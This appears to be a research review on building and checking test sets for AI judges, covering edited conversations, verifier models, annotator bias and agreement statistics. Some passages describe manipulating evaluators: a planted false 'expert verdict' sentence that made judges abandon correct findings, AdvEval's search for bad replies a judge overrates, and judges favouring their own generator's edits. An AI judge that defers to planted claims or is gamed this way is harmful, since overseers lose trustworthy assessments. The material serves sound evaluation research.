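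Tang and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence that the hardest pairs are noisy. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 pairs from each of three difficulty bands. Training on pairs from the easiest 60% gave more than twice the score of training on pairs from the hardest 20%. Wrong labels could explain this, but a small model may also learn less from correct examples that are too hard for it. Removing the 34 pairs barely affects the leaderboard, since restoring them gave a rank correlation of at least 0.997 with the published order.

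### The leaderboard and the weak judges' favorite answer

These are seven of the 21 judges, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Rank | Judge | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 ± 80 |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | 1867 ± 65 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1724 ± 49 |
| 4 | Kimi K2.6 | 1713 ± 54 |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 ± 49 |
| 11 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 ± 43 |
| 21 | GPT-OSS-20B | 762 ± 45 |

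Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and four revised prompts did not close the gap. Tang and colleagues conclude that Opus had reached the limit of its ability. But they also note that Opus sets the length of its own thinking, and it used an average of 549 tokens (pieces of words) per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They left thinking at the default setting, so more thinking might have helped.

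Weak judges tended to label every flaw as evasion. In the worst case, the share of flaws a judge labeled as evasion exceeded the true share by 41.6 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within 2 points of the true share for every type of flaw. In the pair about the flags, GPT-OSS-20B chose the right conversation and the right turn but got no credit because it labeled the refusal as evasion, though Tang and colleagues call that label defensible.

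The same habit can produce a correct answer by luck. In a pair about the seed company Monsanto, where the flaw really was evasion, GPT-OSS-20B was entirely correct and GPT-5.5 chose the wrong conversation. Ignoring the failure type made little difference to the overall ranking (rank correlation 0.968), so a tester who only needs a ranking could leave it out, but keeping it helps show what a judge misunderstands.

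### Changing the generator

To test whether GPT-5.5 had an advantage in judging conversations it wrote, Tang and colleagues used Opus 4.7 to write a smaller set. Of 150 pairs, 131 passed the checks, and the judges' results differed on 107 of those. GPT-5.5 fell from rank 2 to rank 7, and Opus 4.7 rose from rank 11 to rank 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first. Excluding the two generators, the judges kept nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.979). The exact ranks are uncertain with so few pairs, especially since only 53 points separated ranks 3 and 7 on the original leaderboard.

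Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, a term that usually means favoring one's own writing. But the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a preference for its own style would not help it choose between them. It may instead recognize its own way of carrying out an instruction to be evasive or disorganized. *Silencer* (2025) similarly separates the bias of models that write benchmarks from a judge's preference for its own text, and traces that bias to several causes. In translation tests, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) links the advantage to a model's repetitive patterns.

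A model is not always better or worse than other models at catching its own errors. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted false facts in source passages and had three models answer questions from them. The same models then checked the answers against the original passages. On identical answers, the model that had written the answer caught the planted errors 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. Those models repeated the errors unintentionally, whereas RankJudge's generator writes its flaws on purpose, which may explain the different result.

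Changing the generator can also change every judge's score. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-4o in writing flawed answers to 200 questions. All seven judges scored lower on the new answers, by an average of 17.8 percentage points, but their rankings largely held. A tester should therefore choose a generator that is not among the evaluators and treat an absolute score as specific to that generator.

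### Choosing between editing and regenerating

Tang and colleagues also had the judges score each conversation alone, from 1 to 10, for 100 of the pairs. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.81 with the pairwise ranking on the same pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the better conversations more than 4 points higher on average, while the three weakest judges separated them by less than 1 point. The two formats agree broadly, but not closely enough for one to replace the other, so the test should use the same format the evaluator will use.

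Regenerated text also takes more work to check. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a judge that seemed to be 32 percentage points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted in a sample ten times as large and in a controlled experiment. Ballı then read the generated answers and found that a wrong setting had cut them off after a few words, and the gap disappeared when the setting was corrected.

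Edits made by a fixed rule are easier to verify. In Ballı's comparison test, a program that should have changed a number in each of 50 sentences skipped 20 of them, and a simple text comparison found every omission. Ballı concedes that such edits can be unnatural and cover only the errors their designers thought of. When a language model makes the edit, a text comparison can still confirm that only the chosen message changed, but not that the label flipped. For freely generated text, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each generator, language and prompt before calculating any results.

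| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator scores one conversation at a time | Edit | It cannot compare the versions, and the edit isolates the cause of a changed verdict |
| The judge chooses between two conversations | Regenerate | It cannot succeed by finding the only difference |
| The tester suspects that one detail sways the verdict | Edit | Everything else stays the same |
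| Few recorded conversations contain the failure | Regenerate | The plan can create the right situation |
| The test should resemble real use | Edit real conversations | A regenerated pair replaces the real user's messages too |
| Reviewers have little time | Edit | They can concentrate on one change instead of checking two whole conversations |

A tester can also combine the methods by repairing only the flawed turn in the worse conversation of a matched pair. Suppose a judge prefers the repaired version to the flawed one but does not prefer the separately written good conversation to the flawed one. The judge can detect the flaw when nothing else differs, but overlooks it or gives it too little weight when the conversations differ in other ways.

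## Checking the examples with another model

Checking every edit by hand is slow, so testers usually have a verifier discard the failed edits first. This looks circular for the same reason as automatic editing, because a verifier that could always detect whether a label had reversed would already be the evaluator the tester wants. If the verifier makes mistakes, its approval is weak evidence that an edit worked, especially when the evaluator makes the same mistakes. The problem is clearest when the same model edits and checks the examples, as in RankJudge. Similarly, in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), one copy of Llama 3 70B rewrote transcripts of companies' earnings calls to change qualities such as confidence, and another copy scored the results.

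### Why the verifier's task can be easier

The verifier has a narrower task than the evaluator. In the billing conversation, the evaluator is given a reply that refunds $15 and has to detect without help that the customer was owed $30. The verifier is given both versions with the changed word marked, and only has to determine whether $15 is the full overcharge. It can also discard an edit when its answer is uncertain, whereas the evaluator has to label every conversation.

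This defense works only if the criterion is clear, because marking the changed words doesn't help a verifier that misjudges whether the change matters. In their test on scientific claims, Chen and colleagues used separate model families to write, verify and judge the edits. Human annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 label-changing edits that had passed the verifier. They confirmed all 25 edits that extended a claim to a new field, but only 26 of the 45 that turned one observation into a standing fact. The annotators mostly agreed with each other about those 45, so the verifier had passed edits that people could tell had failed.

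A verifier that is asked a narrow question also won't check the rest of the conversation. If it looks only at "$15", it will miss a later message that still mentions a refund of $30.

### When knowing the intended label backfires

Telling the verifier what the edit was supposed to achieve can also persuade it that the edit succeeded. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could run code and query databases to check an agent's work. Adding one false sentence to the prompt, which said that a domain expert had reviewed the transcript and reached the opposite verdict, reversed up to 40% of the verdicts the judges had previously got right. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly and then failed the agent. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge likewise investigated, reached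 the right conclusion and then deferred to the false sentence.

A note asserting that an error was present influenced the judge far more than one asking it to check for the error. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure misled the judge more than notes claiming success, so a verifier told that a reply is now unsatisfactory may be especially likely to agree. An intended label is a weaker hint than an expert's opinion, but even a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the transcript reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

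Some judges are harder to mislead. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges given the plainest prompt hardly moved towards a misleading label, though with another prompt one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, moved almost all the way. Because the effect is hard to predict, it is safer to tell the verifier where the edit is but not which label is intended. The verifier can then label both versions in random order, and a program can compare its answers with the intended labels.

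*BARRED* (2026), a method for creating training data for safety filters, has one model, the advocate, always argue for the intended label, and keeps an example only if every judge on a panel comes to agree. An example that fails even with an advocate is probably bad, but a bad example could survive because no model argues the other side. Adding a second advocate for the original label would make the panel's approval better evidence that the intended label is correct.

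Worked examples in the verifier's prompt can have a similar effect. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge on answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples in the prompt were accepted answers, the judge accepted answers at a rate 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people did. An equal skew towards rejected answers caused no such shift. A verifier's prompt should therefore include failed edits, such as the refund that takes five weeks.

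### Does an independent verifier agree better with people?

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues compared different verifiers. They used FIZLE and FLARE with four generators (two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3) to edit short news items, sentences from film reviews, and pairs of sentences labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Fifteen judge models and 90 native English speakers labeled the edited texts. The human readers labeled 45 edits for each generator and dataset.

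The *label flip rate* is the share of edits whose new label differs from the original:

LFR = (1/*N*) Σₖ 1(*y′*ₖ ≠ *y*ₖ)

Here *N* is the number of edits, *y*ₖ is the correct label of the original text, and *y′*ₖ is the label that the judge gives the edited version. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. The formula measures the flip success rate when people supply *y′*ₖ, but only estimates it when a model does.

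Wang and colleagues ranked the judges by how close their label flip rates came to people's, and grouped them by their relationship to the generator. Independent models that had received no extra training on the dataset ranked best. Averaging the published gaps shows how small their advantage was:

| Judge's relationship to the generator | Average gap from people's flip rate, in percentage points |
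|---|---|
| Independent: from another family, not fine-tuned on the dataset | 26.4 |
| Another model from the same family | 26.8 |
| The same model | 27.6 |
| Distilled: same design and size, trained on a stronger model's output | 29.0 |
| Independent, but fine-tuned on the dataset | 32.4 |

Even the best judge model differed from people by 22.78 points on average. When Llama 3 70B edited film reviews with FIZLE, it judged that 86% of its own edits had changed the label. Phi-4, an independent model, judged that 85% had, while people judged that 42% had. Using Phi-4 as the verifier instead would have made almost no difference.

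Annotator error may explain some of the gap. The annotators judged that every sentence-pair edit had changed the label, for all four generators and both methods, and the paper suggests that inserted keywords swayed them. Without the sentence pairs, the independent models do somewhat better, with an average gap of 23.5 points, compared with 27.2 for the same model.

Other edited examples had no clear correct label. To turn a baseball report into business news, Llama 3 70B wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson struck out 14 "deals" and that a losing streak ended "in the stock market". In its written reasoning, the judge alternated between sport and business before choosing business.

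Matching flip rates would be weak evidence that a verifier agrees with people, because a verifier and a group of people who each accept 60% of the edits could still disagree about as many as 80% of them. The study's texts were also much shorter than most conversations, and all its models are now old. The fine-tuned classifiers were the best at labeling ordinary news items but among the worst at checking edited ones, and this result probably still matters. A model's accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor reason to choose it as a verifier.

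### Several verifiers can share one mistake

Models from different companies still tend to fail on the same items. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, found that its judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A verifier from another family is therefore worth using, but it is far from independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such correlations do to a panel. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, they provide about as much information as

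*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine judges from seven families labeled 1,000 sentence pairs for which Kohli had the labels of 100 people each. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of their accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli made sure that a third of the pairs were ones that people themselves disagreed about, so clearer cases might give better results. Still, after the first two or three verifiers, a tester would learn more by measuring how often they are wrong.

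### Measuring a verifier with known failures

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) used two models to check edits to short reviews and biographies. Each edit was meant to change one attribute and preserve another, such as changing a restaurant review's opinion of the food but keeping its opinion of the service. The two judges, a Qwen3 model and gpt-oss-120b, read each pair of texts in random order, without being told which text was edited or what was supposed to have changed. The study kept an edit only if both judges approved it.

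The first check used restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited and other workers had labeled. Of 529 pairs, 89 were known failures. The two judges together rejected 84% of these failures, and 94% of the pairs they accepted were correct, up from 83% before the check. They also rejected half of the good edits. Some of these had other problems, such as awkward wording, but losing so many is a concern if the judges mostly keep obvious edits.

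The 94% depends on how many edits were good to begin with. If *p* is the flip success rate before screening, *g* the share of good edits that the verifier accepts and *b* the share of bad edits that it accepts, then

share correct after screening = *pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

For the restaurant reviews, *p* = 0.83, *g* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.16, so about 94% of the examples that pass are correct. In the booking study, only 14.5% of GPT-4's attempts to satisfy a dissatisfied SGD user succeeded. If a verifier with the same *g* and *b* had screened those edits, only 35% of the ones it passed would have been correct. A report that two models approved every example is therefore hard to interpret without the flip success rate before screening.

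Klein's other check needs no human labels. It starts with edits that both judges have accepted, plants one known error in each, and counts how many they still accept. These are the results for product reviews edited to add or remove a negation such as "not", with 50 reviews for each type of error:

| Planted error | Qwen3.8-27B accepts | gpt-oss-120b accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same edit judged again) | 88% | 98% | 86% |
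| Opinion reversed | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18% | 68% | 16% |
| Words garbled | 12% | 32% | 10% |
| Minor fact changed | 76% | 88% | 70% |

The first row measures noise, because the judges had already approved exactly the same edits. The other rows show that gpt-oss-120b was nearly useless for detecting a change in the strength of an opinion, so that part of the check depended on the Qwen judge. Klein's rule deliberately allowed minor changes of fact, but a label-flip test should not, because a wrong date or amount alone often determines whether a customer is satisfied.

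gpt-oss-120b, one of the judges in these reviews, had also written the edits and proposed most of the planted errors. It approved 90% of the negation edits, compared with 61% for the Qwen judge. The gap may reflect bias towards its own edits, or gpt-oss-120b may just be a more lenient judge, since it was also more lenient on the restaurant reviews, which people had edited.

For the billing conversation, a tester could take edits that people have confirmed and change "$15" back to "$30" while leaving some harmless rewording in place. A good verifier should reject the altered edits. Other useful errors to plant are a contradiction in a later message and a slower refund, which doesn't matter under the criterion. Fifty examples give only a rough estimate, because a verifier that catches all 50 could still miss about 6% of such errors. The test also covers only errors that someone thought to plant.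 When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 each read 50 of the negation edits that both judges had accepted, they called 12% to 22% of them wrong.

### Searching for disagreement

A strong model can also help to find the evaluator's mistakes, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators*, showed with a program called AdvEval. To find a bad reply that an evaluator overrates, it works as follows:

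1. PaLM 2, a Google model since replaced, writes some replies to a conversation.
2. PaLM 2 rates each reply eight times from 0 to 100, and the average stands in for a human rating. The evaluator under test scores the same replies.
3. The program calculates how far the evaluator's score exceeds PaLM 2's. It returns the ten replies with the largest differences to PaLM 2, which tries to write a reply with a larger one.

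The search stops when the difference is large enough or the budget of 300 queries runs out. AdvEval can also look for good replies that the evaluator underrates. Across four sets of dialogues, it found an overrated bad reply in 92.5% of attempts on average.

AdvEval's 92.5% success rate measures how easily a targeted search can find a weakness in the evaluators, not how often they are wrong. If an evaluator misjudged just 1% of possible replies, 300 random tries would find at least one mistake with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%, and AdvEval's tries are better than random at finding mistakes. The same caution applies to CompliBench, which kept only the altered rules that had fooled a judge.

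Searching for disagreements also turns up the strong model's mistakes. Suppose the strong model is wrong about 3% of replies, the evaluator is wrong about 10%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens for 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.10 = 12.4% of replies. The strong model is the one that is wrong in 0.027 / 0.124 = 22% of these disagreements. If the evaluator's error rate falls to 3%, that share rises to half.

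AdvEval's human check fits this pattern. Three annotators labeled a sample of its dialogue examples, and their majority verdict matched PaLM 2's in only 75% of cases. In one published example, a waiter recommends a fish dish, the diner asks whether it is good, and the supposedly bad reply is "I have never had it." That reply is odd after a recommendation, but it does answer the question. Cases like this are worth having a person examine, as long as nobody treats the strong model's rating as the correct label.

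### Damage that no verifier is looking for

Some faults have nothing to do with the label. The cut-off answers to which Ballı traced the apparent weakness in Turkish came from a five-token output limit in a function that made both the judging and the generation calls. Five tokens were enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B", but DeepSeek also had to write the supposedly false answers within that limit, and none of them was usable. Of these answers, 81% were the beginning of a polite opening such as "Of course", 12% were identical to the correct answer, and the rest were other fragments.

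The usual checks made the false result more convincing. Gemini's calls used separate code without DeepSeek's token limit, and the judge GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100% when Gemini wrote the answers instead. This looked like evidence that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing. After Ballı raised DeepSeek's limit to 300 tokens, 98.8% of DeepSeek's false answers were valid, and GLM's accuracy on them was also 100%.

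A verifier might not catch this kind of damage in a label-flip test. If the billing assistant's reply is cut off after five words, it becomes "I can see both charges." This promises no refund, so "unresolved" is the correct label, and a verifier that checks only the label should approve it. An evaluator that marks the reply down would also be correct, but the test would have measured only whether the evaluator can recognize a reply that stops too soon.

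Simple programs are better at catching such faults. They can compare the lengths of originals and edits, find identical pairs, and record whether the generator stopped because it reached its output limit. The last check matters for current models because hidden reasoning can use up that limit, as Ballı notes. Programs can also enforce rules that a generator ignores. Chen and colleagues rewrote their prompt three times, but the generator still padded scientific claims with phrases that changed their meaning. A program that rejected a fixed list of such phrases then cut the share of padded claims with altered meanings from 67% to 11%.

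## Checking the examples by hand, and what that misses

Programs and verifiers reject many bad edits, but human readers are needed to find out how many remain. Readers, though, tend to accept a proposed label, overlook subtle errors, and disagree about what counts as a good conversation. Hiding the intended label stops them from simply accepting it, but no procedure makes subtle errors obvious or settles differences of opinion.

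### A checking procedure

For the billing conversations, a careful check could work like this:

1. The tester gives the readers the written definitions of "resolved" and "unresolved", with practice cases such as the half refund and the refund that takes five weeks.
2. A program shuffles the edits together with real, unedited conversations. It hides the intended labels and never shows a reader two versions of the same conversation.
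3. Two readers, working alone, answer three questions about each conversation. Is the customer's problem resolved? Does each message fit the ones before it? Could a real assistant have written this reply? They also mark each label as certain, leaning or a guess.
4. A third reader labels the conversations on which the first two disagree, without seeing their answers.
5. The tester compares the readers' labels with the intended ones and records every rejected edit, with the reason.

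If a reader repairs an edit, the repaired version is a new example, and someone else has to check it from the beginning.

As in the booking study, the real conversations keep readers from expecting a particular answer. They also show whether the readers reproduce the recorded labels. But a random sample of real conversations would contain few failures, and people judge rare events badly. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes how readers who all see the same low share of positive cases can start making the same mistakes. The tester should therefore add enough real failures to keep the two labels roughly balanced.

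### Why the questions should be separate

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, built a filter that blocks attempts to get harmful answers out of chatbots. To find out how often it refuses harmless requests, they had a language model write a harmless counterpart to each of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. Three of the authors then rated 100 of the counterparts, without seeing each other's ratings or any model's verdict:

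| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Would complying cause real harm? (1–5) | No request got a 4 or 5 from a majority, and 97 of 100 got none at all |
| Does the request look harmful? (1–5) | Average rating of 1.23 |
| Could a user plausibly have sent it? | Yes, in every rating |

The answers to the first question support the labels. The answers to the second show a limitation, because hardly any of the requests looked harmful. A filter that only reacted to alarming words would have let them through. Choi and colleagues therefore apply these results only to ordinary harmless requests and use two other collections to test requests that resemble attacks. A single question such as "Is this a good example?" would have hidden the difference. For the billing conversations, the equivalent question is whether the reply sounds unhelpful.

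The sample contained only counterparts, so the authors could guess that every request was supposed to be harmless. Mixing in harmful requests would have prevented this and made another of their checks more informative. In that check, two language models rated all 320 counterparts, and one agreed with the human verdicts on 99% of the sample. But those verdicts were all "harmless", so a program that always gave that answer would have agreed on 100%.

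### Readers accept what a model proposes

Showing readers a suggested label can change their answers a great deal. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 people. In its main part, five people read each of 200 excerpts from group discussions in New York about health and vaccination, and chose among 20 labels. Some of them saw labels suggested by GPT-4:

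| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five readers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five readers also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the readers' majority as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 score balances missed labels against wrongly added ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the readers' answers changed. The readers also agreed with each other more often on GPT-4's labels, which a tester could mistake for greater reliability. They took longer with the suggestions, although they probably spent some of the extra seconds answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

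The experiment had no independent answer key, so some of the model's suggestions may have corrected readers' oversights. The labels were also subjective, and readers may be harder to sway on factual questions such as whether a customer got a full refund. But readers who follow the model's suggestions provide little independent evidence that those suggestions are right.

People also accept wrong suggestions when the answer is a matter of fact. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as an AI's, but had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of the numbers from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the figures that broke the written rules about what to count. Everyone saw suggested figures,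 so the experiment does not show how many errors people would have made without them. Still, the 31% catch rate is worrying for label-flip tests, because a failed flip, such as the refund that takes five weeks, is usually wrong only under the written definition.

Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This group accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A review screen should therefore make rejecting an edit as quick as accepting it, and leave repairs until later. Extra work doesn't always deter reviewers, since those who used Dev and colleagues' screen rewrote parts of 14 of the 16 degraded transcripts. In Beck and colleagues' study, offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, while people with less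 favorable attitudes towards AI caught more errors.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows the reviewer an LLM judge's suggested label but makes them choose from the full list instead of clicking "approve". This probably does little to stop reviewers from adopting the suggestion. In two of Schroeder and colleagues' three versions, the suggestions appeared only as a line of text and readers had to select every label themselves, but they still adopted most of the suggestions.

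The procedure in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) is safer because annotators see the model's label only after recording their own. The model's label can still help them catch oversights, which are common in large labeling jobs. An expert who rechecked texts on which the model and the annotators had disagreed found that the annotators had often missed about half of the texts that deserved a given label. A tester who lets readers revise their labels this way should keep both the original and the revised labels.

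If readers have already seen the proposed labels, a correction can at least improve the estimate of how many are right. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) applies one to image labels. In a slightly simplified form, it is

*B* = (*A* − δ) / (1 − δ)

Here *A* is the share of proposed labels that readers accept, δ is the share of wrong labels they would accept, and *B* is the estimated share that are right. The formula assumes that readers accept every correct label. Suppose they accept 85% of the proposed labels. The tester also gives them some labels known to be wrong, and they accept 40% of those. The estimated flip success rate is then (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 75%. The correction doesn't identify which accepted labels are wrong.

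### Subtle edits and long transcripts

An edit subtle enough to test a strong judge is often hard for people to spot too. Tang and colleagues required every flaw in RankJudge to be plausible for a capable assistant and hard to notice on the surface. Unlike their verifier, a reader who is not told the label has to find the flaw unaided.

Suppose a generator changes "$30" to "$15" and both readers overlook it. They label the reply "resolved", and the tester discards a valid edit as a failed flip. Each such mistake removes a hard example, leaving the easier ones.

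A second reading can recover valid edits that the first readers mislabeled. When the readers' label differs from the intended one, a new reader compares the original and edited conversations side by side, with the change marked but the intended label hidden. If this reader finds that the label did reverse, the edit stays in the test, with a note that the first readers missed the flaw. The new reader should also see a random sample of the accepted edits, because otherwise the second reading could add examples to the test but not remove bad ones.

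Long transcripts take a lot of time to check carefully. Wang and colleagues' annotators took an average of 45 minutes to label 15 short texts, or three minutes each. At 250 words a minute, reading an agent transcript of 20,000 words takes 80 minutes. Two readers would need about 267 hours in total to each read 100 such transcripts, and their attention would lapse long before they finished. Readers who check only the edited message and the last reply may be able to judge the label, but they can't tell whether the rest of the transcript is consistent.

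A tester can have a program find every message that mentions the changed fact, then have readers check those passages and read a smaller sample of conversations in full. Planting some contradictions in that sample shows how many the readers miss. If they find 12 of 20 planted contradictions and 9 accidental ones, they have probably found about 60% of the accidental ones, so the true number is around 15. This estimate is too low if accidental contradictions are harder to notice than planted ones.

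### When careful readers disagree

Some disagreement remains even when readers are experts and take their time. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated counseling dialogues in the style of motivational interviewing, which helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 of the dialogues from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including empathy, naturalness and psychological depth. Their agreement was 0.51 on a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close ratings. It was highest, at 0.79, for adherence to motivational interviewing strategies.

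Adherence may have been easier to agree on because the method has a detailed manual for classifying what a counselor does. Testers can similarly replace "Was the counselor empathetic?" with "Did the counselor restate the client's concern before giving advice?" Readers would probably agree more often on the narrower question, but it measures something slightly different, since a counselor can restate a concern without any empathy.

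Raters disagree about short conversations too. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had professional writers produce conversations about everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone or fixing a printer. Five people rated possible next messages for content, style and reasonableness. The preceding conversation averaged 560 characters, but the average kappa was 0.33 and all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

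Recording how confident readers are helps identify disputed cases. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which concerns evaluators of AI agents, three people compared 150 pairs and marked how sure they were. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three felt certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Even people who felt certain often disagreed, so confidence cannot replace a second reader.

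Two readers will still miss many disagreements. If 80% of people would call a reply satisfactory and 20% would not, two readers chosen at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and the reply will look settled. Having five or more readers label a few dozen items would give a better idea of how much opinion varies.

### Removing disputed cases makes the test easier

Many testers keep only the examples on which all readers agree. This removes wrong labels but also difficult cases. A yes-or-no judge that Subasic and colleagues tested scored 0.93 on items where all five readers agreed, 0.80 where three or four agreed, and 0.755 where only two did. With a quarter of the items unanimous, the judge's overall score would be between 0.80 and 0.83. Keeping only the unanimous items would raise it to 0.93 without any change to the judge.

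Filtering by agreement also favors short texts, because each additional claim is another chance for disagreement. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for detecting false claims in model answers, kept an answer only if GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed about every claim in it. This left 75.6% of the answers and raised agreement between human annotators from a kappa of 0.797 to 0.922. The published totals imply that the removed answers contained 8.5 claims on average, compared with 4.3 in those that stayed. A test of agent transcripts that used the same rule would lose most of its longest examples.

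Disputed cases can even determine a study's conclusion. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI. Measured against the labels in a public collection, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then found that 23 of the X-rays did not clearly belong in either class. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be chance. The panel's kappa rose from 0.381 to 0.517 when the 23 X-rays were left out, but Baltay and colleagues warn against treating the higher figure as the panel's reliability.

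They also repeated the analysis twice with all 50 X-rays, counting the disputed ones first as healthy and then as arthritic. The benefit was not statistically significant either way. This check takes little extra work, and a result that holds under both assumptions does not depend on how anyone settles the disputes.

*Graded labels* are another way to keep disputed cases. Instead of a single verdict, each example carries the share of readers who chose each label. Suppose a test has 100 edits. The readers agree that 70 of them reversed the label, and they split two to one in favor of a reversal on the other 30. An evaluator changes its verdict on 63 of the 70 agreed edits and on 12 of the 30 disputed ones:

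| Treatment of the disputed edits | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 63 / 70 | 90% |
| Use the majority label | (63 + 12) / 100 | 75% |
| Use graded labels | (63 + 12 × ⅔ + 18 × ⅓) / (70 + 30 × ⅔) | 86% |

Graded labels give each verdict credit equal to the share of readers who agree with it, and the evaluator's score is its total credit divided by the maximum possible. Removing the disputed edits hides the 18 on which the evaluator agreed with the minority. Using the majority label counts those 18 verdicts as errors, even though one of the three readers agreed with each. Graded labels avoid both problems, but the shares are rough with only three readers, and they don't distinguish a careless answer from a considered one. Reporting results separately for agreed and disputed edits is most informative, and the graded score is the better choice if a single number is necessary.

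*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) presents a score of this kind for judges of software tasks. The score compares the judge with each human rater and gives more weight to items on which the raters agree. On one question about notes that describe code changes, the most disputed half of the items receives 17% of the weight. On another question, 8.5% of the notes had unanimous ratings, so keeping just those would have left 34 of 400.

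He and colleagues also found that scoring disputed items separately can mislead. On the most disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the median human rating much better than the human raters agreed with each other, which made it look better than a person. But when He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place, that person led by a similar margin. If items are selected because certain raters disagree on them, those raters will always look inconsistent, and anyone outside the group will look good by comparison.

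The rule for breaking ties can also bias the labels. In *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark about ambiguous shop policies, about 75% of the disagreements between annotators remained unresolved, and the higher of the two ratings became the label. In a label-flip test, a rule like this would turn every split into "satisfied", so edits meant to spoil a conversation would seem to fail too often, and edits meant to repair one would seem to succeed too often. Discussion is not always more consistent, since X-rays with identical ratings from Baltay and colleagues' panel could still end up with different final grades, whereas a third reader who works alone follows a rule that others can repeat.

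### How much a small audit can show

Many testers check only a sample and apply the result to the rest. Tang and colleagues' audit, for example, found problems in 17 of 120 pairs, or 14.2%. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval for such a share:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 17/120 = 0.142, *n* = 120 and *z* = 1.96, this becomes (0.158 ± 0.064) / 1.032, or 9.0% to 21.5%. If the sample was random, the 583 unreviewed pairs contain between about 53 and 125 problems. Checking four times as many pairs would halve the width of the interval, giving a range of about 11% to 18%.

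Choi and colleagues' raters found no harmful requests among the 100 they read, but that result is compatible with up to eight (about 4%) of the 220 they did not read being harmful. An overall error rate can also hide a group of examples with a much higher one, so a tester should sample each direction of edit and each type of failure separately. In the booking study, most attempts to repair a conversation failed, but a sample drawn from all the SGD edits would have contained few of them.

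Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose two readers decide whether each of 100 edited replies fits its conversation:

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: yes** | 97 | 1 |
| **Reader A: no** | 2 | 0 |

They agree on 97% of the replies. Reader A answers "yes" 98 times and Reader B 99 times, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.9704. Kappa is then

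κ = (0.97 − 0.9704) / (1 − 0.9704) ≈ −0.01

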